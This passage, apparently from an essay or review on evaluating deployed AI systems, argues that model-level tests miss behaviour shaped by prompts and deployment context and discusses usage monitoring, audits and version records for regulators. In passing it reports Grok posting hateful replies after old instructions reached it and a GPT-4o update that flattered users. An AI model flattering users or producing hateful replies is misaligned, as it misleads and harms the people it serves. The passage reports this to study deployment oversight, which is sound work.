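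Every rule that relies on the provider to recognise a change can fail when the change is accidental. The old instructions that reached Grok would count as a component change, but xAI noticed them only after the bot had begun posting hateful replies. Continuous testing might catch such faults if the tests include the contexts where they appear.

### Model-level tests and private monitoring

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection to current tests in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the setting in which people use it. Suppose two medical services use the same weights, but one passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about current medicines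 and allergies before recommending anything. The services will answer a question about drug interactions differently, but neither testing M alone nor verifying that both services use the tested weights would reveal the difference.

One experiment tested three models under four sets of instructions and collected 180 transcripts, about 15 for each combination. Coders who didn't know which instructions the model had received rated how well each answer helped the user check it, on a scale from 0 to 2. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets. A developer therefore can't measure the effect of new instructions on one model and assume that it carries over to another. The ratings measure a helpful quality rather than harmful failures, so they don't show how much a failure rate would change.

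The argument is convincing if it means, as the word "alone" in the title suggests, that model-level evidence is not enough by itself. Such evidence can still support a claim about a deployed system when the developer knows enough about the other parts, for example that a filter can only replace replies with refusals. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI partly share the objection. They say that traditional evaluation results may correlate poorly with behaviour in deployment, which is one reason they developed deployment simulation.

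Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that companies already evaluate their deployed systems directly, through usage data and experiments on live traffic. But they argue that clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a service meets its owner's goals, which it may do without being safe for users. For example, after the GPT-4o update, users liked the version that flattered them. Some companies do measure failures, however, as OpenAI did when it checked its forecasts.

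The documentation audits can't show how common such private checks are. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score reflects missing public evidence, not misconduct. A company that earned no points for traceability may still have a complete internal record of which weights, prompts and filters produced every response. With that record, it could score its own forecasts accurately, although outsiders could not.

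Even with internal access, OpenAI's researchers couldn't tell how much of the weekly variation in failure rates came from the company's own prompt updates. To find out, a developer needs a record of which version of the system was served in each graded conversation.

A regulator could check such records without making them public. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July the AI Office told the code's signatories how data on real use can complement pre-release tests. If those data identified the served version, the AI Office could tell whether a forecast failed because it was inaccurate or because the company had changed the system.
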